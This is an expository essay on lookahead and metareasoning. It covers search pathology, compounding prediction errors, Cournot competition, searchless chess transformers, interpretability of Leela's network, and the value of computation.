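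There are several ways to avoid pathology, and chess seems to have some of each, though it doesn't avoid pathology everywhere. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) examined how the causes of pathology combine in two chess endings, a modified version of the board game kalah, and a sliding-tile puzzle. They found situations in all of them where looking ahead makes the choice worse, and concluded that pathology is more common than people had thought.

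### What another ply is worth

Programmers had good reason to believe that deeper search improved play long before anyone could explain why. Simon and Schaeffer reported in 1992 that searching one ply deeper raised a program's rating by up to 250 points if it had searched only a few plies, and by about 100 points if it played above master level. A program with a 250-point lead should score about 81 per cent against its opponent. The gain probably shrinks because each extra ply changes the program's choice of move less often.

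These numbers are averages over whole games, so the extra ply could still do harm in some positions. They are also little guide to how much one more ply would help a present-day program, which searches some lines much further than others. More recent work still supports searching deeper. Orton (2021), in *Modeling Precomputation In Games Played Under Computational Constraints*, cites a 2013 study by Diogo Ferreira for the finding that deeper search tends to improve play. Zuckerman and colleagues report that in all popular games, programs that search deeper almost always play better.

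Each extra ply also takes more computation than the one before. With 35 moves in each position and perfect move ordering, alpha-beta must examine about six times as many end positions for every extra ply. If the extra ply gains 100 points, doubling the computation gains a little under 40.

Search can help even when the evaluation function contains no knowledge. Beal mentions experiments from 1994 in which he and Martin Smith gave positions random values, and minimax still improved on those values. The likely reason is that the largest of many random numbers tends to be larger than the largest of a few. A program that searches with random values therefore tends to choose positions where it has many moves and its opponent has few, which are usually good positions in chess. Shannon had included the number of legal moves in his evaluation function for the same reason.

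### When the model is wrong

A chess program can calculate exactly where the pieces will be after any sequence of moves, though it may evaluate a position wrongly or predict the wrong reply. Most agents don't have rules that let them calculate outcomes this exactly. A firm that plans ten years ahead has to predict what customers and competitors will do, and an error about the first year can make its forecasts for all the later years wrong.

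Suppose an agent's model predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets n steps in a row right is 0.95ⁿ:

| Steps | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that every step is right | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |

To get all 20 steps right 90 per cent of the time, the model would have to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time at each step, assuming that errors at different steps are independent. Without independence, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time at each step could get all 20 steps right in 95 per cent of its forecasts, if its errors all fell in the other 5 per cent, or in none of them, if every forecast contained exactly one error.

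Being right at every step is also a stricter standard than most decisions need. For a quantity such as a temperature or a price, it matters more how large the error gets. Suppose each step adds a new error of size ε and multiplies the existing error by L. After n steps the error is

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

After 20 steps this is about 9ε if L is 0.9, 20ε if L is 1, and 57ε if L is 1.1. In a room with a thermostat, L is below 1 because the heating corrects any difference from the set temperature, so a mistake about this morning's temperature hardly affects the forecast for tonight. In the early stages of an epidemic, L is above 1 because each case the forecaster misses causes more cases.

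An agent can limit the effect of prediction errors by planning many steps ahead but taking only one before it observes the result and plans again. Each new plan then starts from what actually happened. Chess programs do this when they search again after each of the opponent's moves.

Shallow search can also be better when there is no opponent, because of how an agent divides its time between looking and moving. Luštrek describes experiments on finding paths across maps from commercial computer games, with an algorithm that looks d steps ahead, moves d steps and then looks again. Looking further ahead quite often gave worse results, though usually not by much. With a small d, the agent planned less well each time but planned more often. The algorithm also learns about the map as it goes, and it learned more effectively when d was small. *Thinking Too Much* points out that this matters in a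 computer game, where the program has to respond quickly and shouldn't spend time on deeper search that doesn't help.

### Planning less far ahead on little data

Nan Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that when an agent has estimated its model from little data, it can make better choices with a shorter planning horizon, that is, by counting results less far into the future. This is true even if the agent cares about the distant future and has all the computing power it needs to plan for it. They explain that a long horizon lets the agent fit its plan to chance patterns in the data, much as a statistician can fit a complicated curve too closely to a few points.

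In a simple example, option A pays 3 now, and each of ten other options pays 1 now. Every option also later pays either 0 or 20, with equal probability. These later payments average 10 for every option, so A is the best choice. The agent doesn't know these probabilities, but it has seen each option's later payment once.

An agent that ignores the later payments picks A, which is the right choice. If it instead assumes that each option will pay what it paid last time, it picks A only if A happened to pay 20 or all ten others happened to pay 0, so it picks the wrong option almost exactly half the time. With a thousand observations of each option, it would almost never go wrong, because the averages would all be close to 10.

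The short horizon works here only because the later payments don't differ on average. If one of the other options made later payments worth 15 on average, that option would be the best, and an agent that ignored later payments would miss it however much data it had. The right horizon therefore depends on how good the data are and how much the distant consequences differ. An agent that knew how unreliable a single observation is could do better than either rule by counting the later payments but giving them little weight.

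### Several players who look ahead

In chess one player's gain is the other's loss, but when players partly share interests, how well they do together also matters. *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta, 2018) studies players who each look k moves ahead and care only about their own payoff. A player with k = 1 considers only the immediate effect of her move, while a player with k = 2 also considers the next player's reply.

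One of their games is a standard model of competition by the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Two firms make the same product, and the price falls as they make more of it. Suppose that production is free, that the firms make amounts x and y, and that the price is 1 − x − y. If the firm making x looks one move ahead, it maximises

x(1 − x − y)

which means that it makes x = (1 − y)/2. If both firms do this, each makes 1/3.

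If the firm looks two moves ahead, it adds the profit it expects after its rival replies with (1 − x)/2, so it maximises

x(1 − x − y) + x(1 − x)/2

The best x now satisfies 3x + y = 1.5. The firm makes more than before because it expects its rival to cut back in response. If both firms reason like this, each makes 3/8. In the table, total benefit is both firms' profits plus what buyers gain by paying less than the product is worth to them:

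| Who looks two moves ahead | Output of firms A and B | Profit of A | Profit of B | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.333 and 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| Only A | 0.400 and 0.300 | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.455 |
| Both | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.469 |

Mirrokni and colleagues report that when both firms look two moves ahead, total output rises by 12.5 per cent and the total benefit by about 5.5 per cent. They also found that two moves is the best amount of foresight for society in this game, so looking further ahead would reduce the total benefit.

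Each firm earns more by looking two moves ahead, whatever its rival does, but when both do so, each earns less than if neither had. Their predictions are also wrong. A firm that looks two moves ahead can only treat its rival as looking one move ahead, so each expects the other to cut its output to about 0.31. But the rival also looks two moves ahead and keeps its output at 0.375.

In other games the effect on the joint result can be much larger. Mirrokni and colleagues studied auctions in which advertisers bid for places beside search results. If bidders look only one move ahead, the auction can settle on an allocation that is arbitrarily bad for them as a group, but if they look two moves ahead, the total value is always at least a fixed fraction of the best possible. In a class of games about sharing resources, players have this kind of guarantee when they look one move ahead, but looking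 two moves ahead can leave them with almost none of the best possible total. Drivers choosing between roads that slow down as traffic increases have such a guarantee with either amount of foresight.

These are mostly worst-case results, so they don't show what usually happens when people look further ahead in such games. In *The multi-player version of minimax displays game-tree pathology* (1991), Mutchler proved that the kind of pathology Beal and Nau found can also occur with several players, for a version of minimax in which each player tries to maximise his own score.

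## Can a player choose well with little or no looking ahead?

A player in the counter game who faces a million counters can divide by three, get a remainder of one, and take one counter. That leaves 999,999, a multiple of three, and she wins if she leaves a multiple of three on every later turn. The complete tree has so many lines of play that their number has 208,988 digits, but she doesn't need to examine any of these lines.

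A policy is a rule that gives a move for each position. "Take the remainder after dividing by three" is a policy for every winning position in the counter game. A player whose policy gets the best possible result from every position needs no lookahead. If she instead has exact values, including the distance to the win, she needs to look only one ply ahead.

In chess, nobody has an exact policy or exact values except when few pieces are left, and small errors add up. If a policy picks a sound move 99 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, a player who follows it for 40 moves will get through only 67 per cent of games without a mistake (0.99⁴⁰). How well someone can play without looking ahead therefore depends on how accurate their policy or values are.

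### Where the calculation happened

The player who divides by three relies on somebody else's proof, and a player who uses a tablebase relies on the retrograde analysis that produced it. AlphaZero's network learned from games in which a search chose the moves. In all three cases, the computing took place before the game.

This can save a great deal of work if the result is used often enough. Suppose it costs C to prepare a rule, r to use it once, and c to work out one choice from scratch. Preparing the rule pays off after n choices if

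n(c − r) > C

The rule for the counter game almost immediately saves more computation than it took to work out, while a table for a position that will never come up again saves none.

The preparation doesn't have to be intentional. The rat that repeats its turns in the maze also has a stored policy. Arbital calls systems of this kind "pseudoconsequentialist". Another example is a program that has learned the video game Pong by trial and error. It may have no model of what will happen if it moves its paddle, but training strengthened the responses that won earlier games. In both cases, the consequences of earlier behaviour explain the current behaviour. So consequences may have shaped what an agent does even if it does well without predicting anything.

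Chess players study openings before a game so that they can play the first moves quickly from memory. In Orton's model, each player can use a strong but slow method before the game to find and store moves for a set of positions, with a small penalty for each position stored. During the game, the player makes the stored move at once if the position is in the set and otherwise has to work out a move under time pressure. In one of Orton's examples, Stockfish gets an hour to prepare each stored move but only a second for each move it works out during the game.

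The amount a player needs to store depends on how predictable the opponent is. Suppose that 20 good moves are enough to give her a winning advantage. If her opponent always replies in the same way, she needs to store only 20 moves. If he chooses at random between two replies each time, and different lines never lead to the same position, she needs

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575

Orton proves a general version of this, in which the number of positions that suffices grows exponentially with how unpredictable the opponent's play is. He also shows that, under certain conditions, a player who does well against a prepared opponent must vary his moves. Chess players with unlimited computation would not need randomness, because some move is always at least as good as the rest. But when computation is limited, a player who always chooses the move that looks best is easier to prepare for, and varying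 moves means sometimes choosing one that looks slightly worse.

### What chess masters recognise

People can't store a move for every chess position either, but strong players seem to store a lot of knowledge that helps them choose. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot began studying this in the late 1930s. He showed players positions from games they didn't know and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. The grandmasters chose better moves than the weaker players but didn't look much further ahead. According to Simon, a grandmaster examines perhaps 100 branches before moving.

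People who think aloud probably leave out some of their thoughts, so the true number could be higher. But it would have to be tens of thousands of times higher to match what AlphaZero examines in a minute. Grandmasters also win most of their games in exhibitions where they play dozens of opponents at once and spend a few seconds on each move.

Experiments on memory suggest how grandmasters manage with so little search. A player sees a position from a real game, with about 25 pieces, for a few seconds and then tries to rebuild it. Simon reports that a grandmaster puts about 23 of the pieces in the right places, and an ordinary player about 6. If the pieces are placed at random, the grandmaster's advantage almost disappears. Grandmasters therefore do better because they recognise familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remember each group as a single item, not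 just because they have better memories. Simon estimated that a grandmaster knows about 50,000 of these patterns. Fernand Gobet and Simon found in 1996 that strong players keep a small advantage on random boards, presumably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

These experiments measure memory rather than choice. Simon proposed that the two are connected because a familiar pattern reminds the player of moves that tend to be good when it occurs. The player can then examine a few promising moves instead of 30 or more.

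In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden and colleagues studied a simpler game, in which players try to get four in a row on a board with four rows and nine columns. They built a model of a player who scores positions by features such as three pieces in a row, and who searches the most promising lines first. They fitted the model to people's moves to estimate how far ahead each person looked. Planning depth rose with expertise, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games played on a mobile app. Experts also remembered and rebuilt positions more accurately.

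This need not conflict with de Groot's finding. Most of his players were already good at chess, while beginners at an unfamiliar game have more room to improve their lookahead. He also relied on what a small number of his players said. Recognition can make a search deeper without making it larger. A player who considers ten moves in every position needs 100 branches to look two plies ahead, but if she considers only two, she can look six plies ahead with 64 branches. So both studies are consistent with experts looking further ahead because they recognise which moves they can ignore.

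Monroe and colleagues also trained a network to predict the moves that people make in fast online games. It predicts the move played 57.1 per cent of the time without search. Adding search to an older network for the same task raised its accuracy only from 55.7 to 55.9 per cent. We would expect these results if people rely heavily on patterns when they play quickly, but they are weak evidence of this, because a network can also learn to predict moves that people found by looking ahead.

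### A network trained on Stockfish's answers

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested how far a program could get with stored skill alone. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, describe how they trained a network on the results of someone else's search:

1. They took the positions from 10 million online games and listed all the legal moves in each.
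2. They gave Stockfish 16 a twentieth of a second to estimate the chance of winning after each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates.
3. They trained a transformer with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move.
4. To choose a move in a game, they ran the network once for each legal move and took the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

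The network has to judge positions it has never seen. Only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions in a set of 10,000 chess puzzles were in its training data, yet it solved 95.4 per cent of the puzzles, finding every move of each solution. In fast games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs.

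They suggest several reasons for the difference. People often resign when they are losing badly, whereas programs play on. The two groups of opponents rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also be better at punishing the network's occasional tactical mistakes. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, argue that the evidence does not justify calling networks of this kind "grandmaster", because nobody has tested them at the longer time limits of serious tournaments.

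The network also played worse than Stockfish, the chess engine it was trained to imitate. In the researchers' own tournament, Stockfish had a rating of 2711 with a twentieth of a second per legal move, while the network had a rating of 2299. Stockfish should therefore score about 91 per cent of the points in games between them.

Preparing the training data took about 8,864 days of computing on a single processor. Stockfish spent about 1.5 seconds on each position, so even if the network chose moves instantly, it would have to choose about 510 million of them to save as much time as Stockfish spent on the data. This estimate excludes the computing needed to train the network, and the network's moves are worse than Stockfish's. Ruoss and colleagues were testing whether a network could approximate a search, and they say theirs is too slow to do well in computer tournaments.

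Some of its failures come from having no plan. The network receives only the current position, not the earlier ones, so it can't detect when a move will repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. In very good positions, several moves may all have a predicted chance of winning close to 100 per cent. The network can then switch between winning plans from move to move without completing any of them, and sometimes it fails to win.

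Ruoss and colleagues added a check for repetition. They also let Stockfish choose among the five best moves when all five had predicted winning chances above 99 per cent and Stockfish confirmed this. The system rated 2895 therefore had a little help from search in positions it was already winning easily.

### How much a little search adds

The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with and without their tree search. Without it, each program either took the move its policy network rated most likely or looked one ply ahead and chose by its value network. Ruoss and colleagues report these ratings:

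| Program | Policy network only | One ply ahead with the value network | Tree search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

If the policies and values were exact, all three columns would be about equal. Because they are approximate, looking one ply ahead adds 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela, and the tree search adds over 400 more in both cases. Looking one ply ahead takes about 30 evaluations instead of one, still far fewer than the 400 simulations. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) also concludes that searching one ply with a value network works better than taking a move straight from a policy network.

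Good stored skill can make up for much of a lack of search. Leela's policy network alone was rated far above AlphaZero's policy network, and only 178 points below AlphaZero with tree search.

### Results since 2024

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports that the first Chessformer matched earlier grandmaster-level transformers with a thirtieth of the computation. Miłosz and colleagues regard a later version, which Leela has released, as the strongest network that plays without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a recent Leela network, playing without search, won all five of its games against a player rated above 2100. Five games against one player can't establish that the network plays like a grandmaster.

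*CHSM8* (2026) gives newer ratings for DeepMind's networks, based on games against Stockfish. The largest, with 270 million parameters, is rated 2505, below the 2584 of a network half its size. The paper also describes ChessLFM, a model that gains about 310 points by searching but then takes about 30 times as long per move. Two of the CHSM8 networks, without searching, are still 50 to 70 points stronger than ChessLFM with search.

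Language models learn mainly to continue text, and some have learned chess from the games in their training data. Ruoss and colleagues rated GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, at 1755 in games against chess programs. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports a rating of about 2630 for a chess-trained version of Llama, Meta's language model. The model won or drew more than half its games against Stockfish set to a rating of about 2500.

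General-purpose models did much worse in *LLM CHESS* (2025), which tested more than 50 of them. OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, reached a rating of only 758. The models had to request the board and submit their moves in a conversation, so the test also measured how well they followed instructions. The paper predates the general-purpose models of 2026, so it doesn't show how well those play.

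Results for reasoning models need separate treatment because these models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps can include possible moves and replies. *CHSM8* gives a rating of 2354 to QUEEN, a reasoning language model that plays chess. That rating may be evidence of what written lookahead can achieve rather than of how well a player can do without lookahead.

These ratings were measured against different opponents and under different time limits, so small differences between them mean little. The best programs that search are clearly much stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on one computer rating list in April 2026.

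### Does a network without search look ahead?

A network that chooses a move in one pass doesn't build a game tree, but its internal calculations might still represent later moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for such representations in one of Leela's policy networks, which is rated above 2600 on Lichess without search. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them in 15 successive layers.

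The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles whose solutions take at least three plies: a move, the reply, and a second move by the same player. They removed the puzzles that Leela's network got wrong and those that a weaker network could solve, since the latter may not need lookahead. About 22,500 remained.

For each puzzle, the researchers changed the position slightly, such as by moving one piece, in a way that altered the network's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the network's output changed a lot, that square must have held information the network needed.

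The square where the player's second move would land mattered unusually often. Replacing its numbers in the tenth layer lowered the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among the other squares, leaving out the two with obvious importance, even the one with the largest effect in each puzzle would typically cut 50 per cent only to about 37 per cent.

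They also found a connection that often passes information from the square of the second move to the square of the first. Cutting just this connection, out of about 1.5 million, reduced the odds of the correct move by a factor of more than four in over a tenth of the puzzles. Finally, they trained a simple program to read the player's second move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random settings.

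The combined evidence is convincing because it shows that the network represents a later move and that this representation affects its choice of the current move. But Jenner and colleagues selected hard puzzles that the network solves, so their results don't show that it looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also studied only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares different lines, as a search does.

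In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to later moves in the same network. He found traces of the player's moves up to the seventh ply, although they were much weaker for more distant moves. In 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, he disturbed the network's information about the later move in one line. This often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line, which is some evidence that it compares the two lines.

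Cruz says he can't tell whether the network is truly planning or doing something closer to sophisticated pattern matching. The answer depends partly on what counts as planning. Unlike an ordinary search, which can run longer when a position is difficult, the network has 15 layers for every position. Some of what it does in those layers nevertheless seems to be lookahead. "No search" therefore means that nobody wrote a search for the program to run, but training may still have produced some lookahead inside the network.

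### Correct moves that the network doesn't play

Internal lookahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct move, but the final output was a different move. They call these forgotten puzzles and found 8,648 for closer study. Almost half of them end in checkmate.

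Repeating Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles showed much the same signs of lookahead as in the puzzles the network solves. So the network computes information about the right continuation but then chooses another move, usually a quieter one. In the general set of puzzles, 57 per cent of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of those the network solves.

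To test whether a preference for safe moves caused the errors, the researchers adjusted the numbers in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. This is good evidence that the preference for safe moves causes many of the errors, though the researchers tested this cause in only one network.

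A single ply of lookahead would help with most of these puzzles. In 97.0 per cent of them, the program's value network rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the chosen one. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the full search that Leela uses in training, its most visited move was correct in 99.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. But because the policy also guides the search and gives the wrong move a higher probability, the program needs more simulations to find the right one.

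Training on puzzles might make the network less cautious, and Miłosz and colleagues tried this with a newer Leela network. Training on puzzles alone produced the largest gains in solving them, but it lowered the network's rating in games by about 260 points, so it should score only about 18 per cent against its earlier version. This is probably because, unlike most positions in games, every puzzle contains a winning move. The caution that makes the network miss a sacrifice in a puzzle may therefore be useful in most game positions.

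Training the network further by having it play against itself without search raised its success rate on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. During this training, a penalty kept it from abandoning moves that the original network had rated highly.

### Unfamiliar positions

Learned skill depends on the positions it was learned from. This causes problems even in ordinary chess when a network learns from a stronger program. Miłosz and colleagues point out that Leela's training games contain moves chosen by search. A network that plays without search makes different mistakes, which lead to positions that are less common in those games. An early error can then make later errors more likely.

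A stronger test is Chess960, which has almost the same rules as chess but starts with the back-row pieces in one of 960 arrangements. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), DeepMind's largest searchless network drops close to amateur level at Chess960. Grandmasters' memory for positions similarly gets worse when an experimenter places the pieces at random, but Chess960 positions are far from random, and grandmasters still play them well.

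In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), a transformer that plays without searching still chose legal moves in positions very unlike its training data. It partly adapted to Chess960 but did worse than programs that search. A program that searches can calculate exactly where its moves lead from any starting arrangement, so only its evaluations depend on what it learned from other positions.

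Search doesn't remove the problem if those evaluations are bad enough. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. It won more than 97 per cent of its games by leading KataGo into unusual positions where it made serious blunders. Human experts learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. KataGo searched before every move, and more search reduced its losses but didn't eliminate them.

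## How long should an agent think before it acts?

A chess player in a tournament has looked at several lines and thinks advancing her c-pawn is probably best. She could play it now and save her time for later moves. If she keeps thinking, she could check the pawn move further, examine a bishop move that looks almost as good, or look for moves she hasn't noticed. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) uses this example to introduce metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations to do and when to stop.

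A player with limited time can't think longer about every move, so she needs some idea of where extra thought is likely to help.

### What one more computation is worth

In 1966 the American decision theorist Ronald Howard worked out how much an agent should be willing to pay for a piece of information. The British mathematician I. J. Good, and later the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, applied the same idea to thinking. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the choice from one more piece of thinking, less its cost:

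VOC(c) = E[value of the best-looking option after c] − value of the best-looking option now − cost of c

Suppose move A is certainly worth 0.50. Move B is worth 0.80 with probability 0.3 and 0.30 with probability 0.7, so its expected value is 0.45. If the player has to move at once, she should choose A and get 0.50. If she first finds out what B is worth, she will play B when it is worth 0.80 and A otherwise, which gives her

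0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.59

So finding out improves her expected result by 0.09, and she should do it if the time it takes would lower that result by less than 0.09. But if B could only be worth 0.42 or 0.48, finding out which wouldn't improve her expected result, because she would play A in either case.

A search that sometimes gives the wrong answer is worth less. Suppose she has a search that is equally reliable whether B is good or bad:

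| How often the search is right | Expected value of B after a favourable answer | Improvement in her result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.496 | 0 |

The search that is right 60 per cent of the time gives her some information, but even after a favourable answer, B is still slightly worse than A.

Leaving aside the time and other resources it uses, a computation can't have negative value, because the agent can always ignore the result. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2027; preprint July 2026) gives a short proof. The pathology Beal and Nau found doesn't contradict this, because their programs treated estimates as facts, while the proof applies to an agent that knows how reliable each result is.

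Tuisov also shows that the most informative computation may be far from the most valuable one. Suppose an agent must guess the answers to two yes-or-no questions and has time to look up one of them. The answer to the first is equally likely to be yes or no, and a wrong guess carries a penalty of 0.01. The answer to the second is no with probability 0.9, and a wrong guess carries a penalty of 1. Looking up the first answer gives a full bit of information but reduces the expected penalty by only 0.005. Looking up the second gives less than half a bit but reduces the expected penalty by 0.1, 20 times as much. Shrinking the first penalty can make this ratio as large as one likes. However, for a wide class of problems, a computation that gives very little information about the right decision can't be worth much.

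A common form of Monte Carlo tree search chooses which moves to simulate using a rule designed for gamblers at a row of slot machines, who want to win as much money as possible across all their pulls. Such a rule tends to avoid moves that look bad. But a simulated loss only uses computing time, and simulating a doubtful move may reveal that it is the best one. Sezener reports that Hay and colleagues improved this kind of search just by using the value of information to choose the first move of each simulation.

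### Computations that are useful only together

Suppose now that A is certainly worth 0.65, and B is worth 1 if both of the opponent's replies fail and 0 otherwise. Each reply fails with probability 0.6, independently of the other, so B's expected value is 0.36. If the player checks one reply and finds that it fails, B's expected value rises to 0.60, which is still less than A's. Checking either reply on its own is therefore worth nothing, and a player who estimates the value of one computation at a time will play A immediately.

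If she checks both, she gets

0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.65 = 0.776

which is 0.126 more than A. Suppose each check costs 0.02. She needs the second only if the first goes well, so her expected cost is 0.032 and she still gains 0.094.

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, have an example in which the best test to run first would be worthless on its own. A robot has come to a gap in the floor, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it should walk away unless it is certain. It can run these tests:

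| Test | If yes, the gap may be | If no, the gap may be |
|---|---|---|
| Is the robot inside a building? | staircase | staircase, hole or canyon |
| Does a dropped object hit the ground audibly? | staircase or hole | hole or canyon |
| Can the robot walk around the gap? | staircase or hole | staircase, hole or canyon |

When a test could give either answer in the gap's true state, both answers are equally likely. With time for only one test, the robot should ask whether it is inside, because neither of the other tests can make it certain. Asking is worth 1/3. With time for two tests, it should drop an object first. If it hears a sound, it should then ask whether it is inside. If it hears no sound, it should try to walk around the gap. This plan is worth 5/12, while starting with either of the other tests is worth only 1/3.

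To value a computation correctly, an agent has to consider what it will compute afterwards. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) defines two extreme cases. The static value of an option assumes the agent will do no more computing before its later choices, and the dynamic value assumes it will resolve all its remaining uncertainty before making them.

In one example, a person chooses between a room with two boxes and a room with five, then takes one box from that room. Each box holds an unknown amount of money. Suppose each is equally likely to hold £100 or nothing. The static value of either room is £50. The dynamic value is £100 times the chance that at least one box holds money, which comes to £75 for the small room and about £97 for the large one. So the large room is better if she can look inside all the boxes before taking one. If she can look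 inside only one, she will take it if it is full and another if it is empty, which is worth £75 in either room.

Sezener and Dayan prove that the expected value of an option, given any finite amount of further computing, lies between its static and dynamic values. They also used both measures to choose which simulations to run in a tree search, and report results competitive with the best existing methods. Neither measure is exactly right for a player who is short of time. As Sezener notes, she may reasonably avoid a complicated move because she won't have time to work through it.

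Tuisov writes down the exact rule. Let h be the record of what the agent has computed so far, and V(h) the lowest total of computing costs and expected loss from a bad choice that it can achieve from there. Then V(h) is the smaller of

- the expected loss if the agent acts now, and
- the smallest value, over all available computations c, of cost(c) + E[V(h with the result of c added)].

The agent should stop thinking when acting now is at least as good as every way of continuing to think. If the number of computations is limited, one can work out when to stop by backward induction, as in the counter game. But Tuisov points out that this is generally as hard as the agent's original problem.

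Many practical search rules can be seen as approximations to it. At each step, route-finding programs often examine the place with the smallest g + wh, where g is the distance travelled so far, h is an estimate of the distance remaining, and w is a weight. Tuisov shows that this place is the most valuable one to examine if the program already has a route, examining a place reveals the best route through it, every examination takes the same amount of computation, and the errors in the estimates follow the same pattern everywhere. In practice, examining a place usually reveals only its neighbours, not the best route through it.

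### Thinking about how long to think

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. For the moves A and B it takes only a few multiplications, but a chess program that did this before examining each position would examine far fewer positions. Sezener thinks that when the ordinary method of reasoning is already good, perfect metareasoning would often do worse than none, because it would lead to the same choice after more computation. Some metareasoning may be better than either none or perfect metareasoning. Sezener compares this to training a neural network, where many quick, slightly wrong adjustments usually work better than a few slow, exact ones.

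This leads to a regress. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She could pick an amount at once, or first choose a method of working it out. But she could also think about how to choose a method, and about how to think about that. If the original problem was incomplete because it left out her ways of deliberating, each larger problem that replaces it is incomplete for the same reason.

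The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, considered a version of this question in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its logical conclusion, "look before you leap" would require a person to choose now a single plan for the rest of her life, covering every possible circumstance. Savage thought this was ridiculous as practical advice, since nobody could plan even a picnic that way. He recommended looking before leaping only within small, isolated problems, but could give no general rule for isolating them.

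Good suggested in 1971 that a rational agent should aim for what he called type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". For each decision, the agent would carry out whichever series of computations leads to the best result after accounting for the resources they use. Russell and Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that something has to select that series. A type II rational chess program would examine exactly the positions that lead it to the best move it can reach in time, but finding out which positions those are may take longer than an ordinary search.

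In 1991, the economist Barton Lipman proposed following the regress to its end. As Thorstad explains it, one keeps enlarging the decision problem, typically through infinitely many levels, until it converges to a problem that includes every way of deliberating. The agent should then take the best option in that final problem, which may be to stop thinking and act. The regress therefore need not make a rational choice impossible. However, Thorstad objects that the final problem has little to do with anything a limited agent faces. He also cites a result by Philippe Mongin, who took a related approach and found a solution only when the agent's method of deliberating ignores all evidence and returns the same act whatever the circumstances.

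Even one level of metareasoning can be too hard to do perfectly. In another example from Conitzer and Sandholm, a newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to improve the delivery routes in three cities, and knows exactly how much it would save with any amount of computing time on each. If it has five hours, it should spend three on one city and two on another. If it has six, it should spend them all on the third city, which saves more than the other two together, but only if it gets the full six hours.

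Conitzer and Sandholm prove that dividing up the time is NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. Most researchers think no such method exists, but unlike the result about generalized chess, this is unproven. The problem becomes easy if each extra hour on a city saves less than the hour before, because the company can then give each hour to the city where it saves the most. But many programs take time to set up before they improve anything, so the savings often don't follow that pattern.

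The other two problems involve uncertainty. A robot that can test several places before choosing where to dig for metal faces an NP-hard problem, which means it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. This is true even if each place can be tested only once, each test has two possible results, and each place can only be worth −1, 0 or 1. Problems like the one with the gap in the floor are even harder in general, because they are PSPACE-hard, which means they are at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

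These results concern exact solutions to the worst cases. Conitzer and Sandholm say the results aren't an argument against metareasoning, and they suggest looking for methods that are approximately right or usually fast. The proofs do show that choosing computations perfectly isn't always easier than making the decisions those computations serve.

### Choosing a program

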